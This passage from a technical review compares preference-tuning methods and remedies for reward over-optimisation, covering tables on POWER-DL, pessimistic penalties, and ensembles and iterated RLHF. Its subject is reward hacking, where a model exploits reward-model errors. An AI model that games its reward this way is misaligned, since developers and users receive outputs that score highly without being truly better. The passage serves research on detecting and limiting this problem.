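| Instruct | Own outputs, HelpSteer2 prompts | 40.9% | 39.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
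| Base | UltraFeedback | 22.5% | 19.1% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Instruct | Own outputs, UltraFeedback prompts | 44.2% | 46.0% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL also did best on Arena-Hard in three of the four settings. Adding dynamic labels improved on POWER in every setting, by two to four points. The evidence for the fine-tuning term is weaker, because adding one to DPO helped in only one setting. POWER's advantage over DPO may come as much from dividing by length, which SimPO also does, as from the fine-tuning term.

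The benchmarks also don't measure either kind of reward hacking directly. For the Instruct models, a reward model labelled the pairs by always ranking the higher score first, so those labels had none of the random noise the theory addresses. POWER-DL still helped these models, which suggests that some of its benefit has another source.

### What the remedies cost

Raising β is the simplest remedy, and it is exactly right when the errors are independent and normal. But it gives up real gains when the reward is accurate. In the first table of this section, β = 2 limits the damage from the overrated output, but with correct scores it gives a true reward of only 1.22, against 2.55 at β = 0.5. A penalty also does not make the reward model more accurate. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its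 starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

As 1/β increases, the average true reward under π* changes at a rate equal to the covariance of true reward and score under π*. A developer should therefore lower β only while this covariance is positive, meaning that outputs with higher scores still tend to have higher true reward under π*. Khalaf and colleagues use a version of this condition to tune soft best-of-N. Checking it requires true rewards for a sample of outputs, perhaps from people or a more expensive judge, because the problem can't be detected from the reward model's own scores. Even in RSO's successful summarisation experiment, the win rate was ten points higher under the reward model that labelled the pairs than under the gold judge.

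*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-N with 75 candidate actions and temperatures from about 0.06 to 2 on 60 robot-control cases, repeating each ten times. Moderate temperatures gave better outcomes than always choosing the highest-scoring action, but no single temperature was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

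Another option is to limit the reward, as QRPO does by using quantiles, which lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues point out a drawback with the example of a trading system. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so capping the reward would give the system no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

Pessimistic rewards subtract a penalty from scores that seem unreliable. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers and use its prediction error as the penalty. The error is large for unusual answers, so they lose points. The table shows accuracy at N = 512, with the network trained only on GSM8K problems.

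| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as computing the reward. On the last two tests, the method did best when it chose the most typical answer regardless of reward. This is good evidence that the reward model was misleading there, but weaker evidence that pessimism helps get more out of a useful reward. The penalty can also reject an answer that is unusual because it is unusually good. Yu and colleagues similarly find that an earlier method, which keeps the whole distribution close to the reference model, is too cautious in practice. For developers who care about win rates rather than average reward, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and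 Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking.

Ensembles average the scores of several reward models. If s = t = 1 and four models make independent errors, the real share of the gain rises from 50% to 80%. If half the error variance is common to all four, perhaps because they were trained on the same labels, it rises only to about 62%. The developer also has to run four reward models for every output.

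*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested ensembles of reward models over four rounds of reinforcement learning, with new labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model in each round. The language model had 410 million parameters, and β was only 0.0001. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In later rounds, averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds so far was no better than using the newest model alone. Taking the lowest of those scores worked better with 160-million-parameter reward models than with 70-million-parameter ones, and came close to the best method.

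That method trained a single reward model on the labels from every round and restarted the language model from its original state each time. It avoided the collapse, although a little over-optimisation remained after four rounds. Restarting discards the previous round's training, but continuing from an over-optimised model was worse because later rounds often failed to repair it. Improvements also slowed after the third round, while training the reward model took more compute with each new batch of labels.
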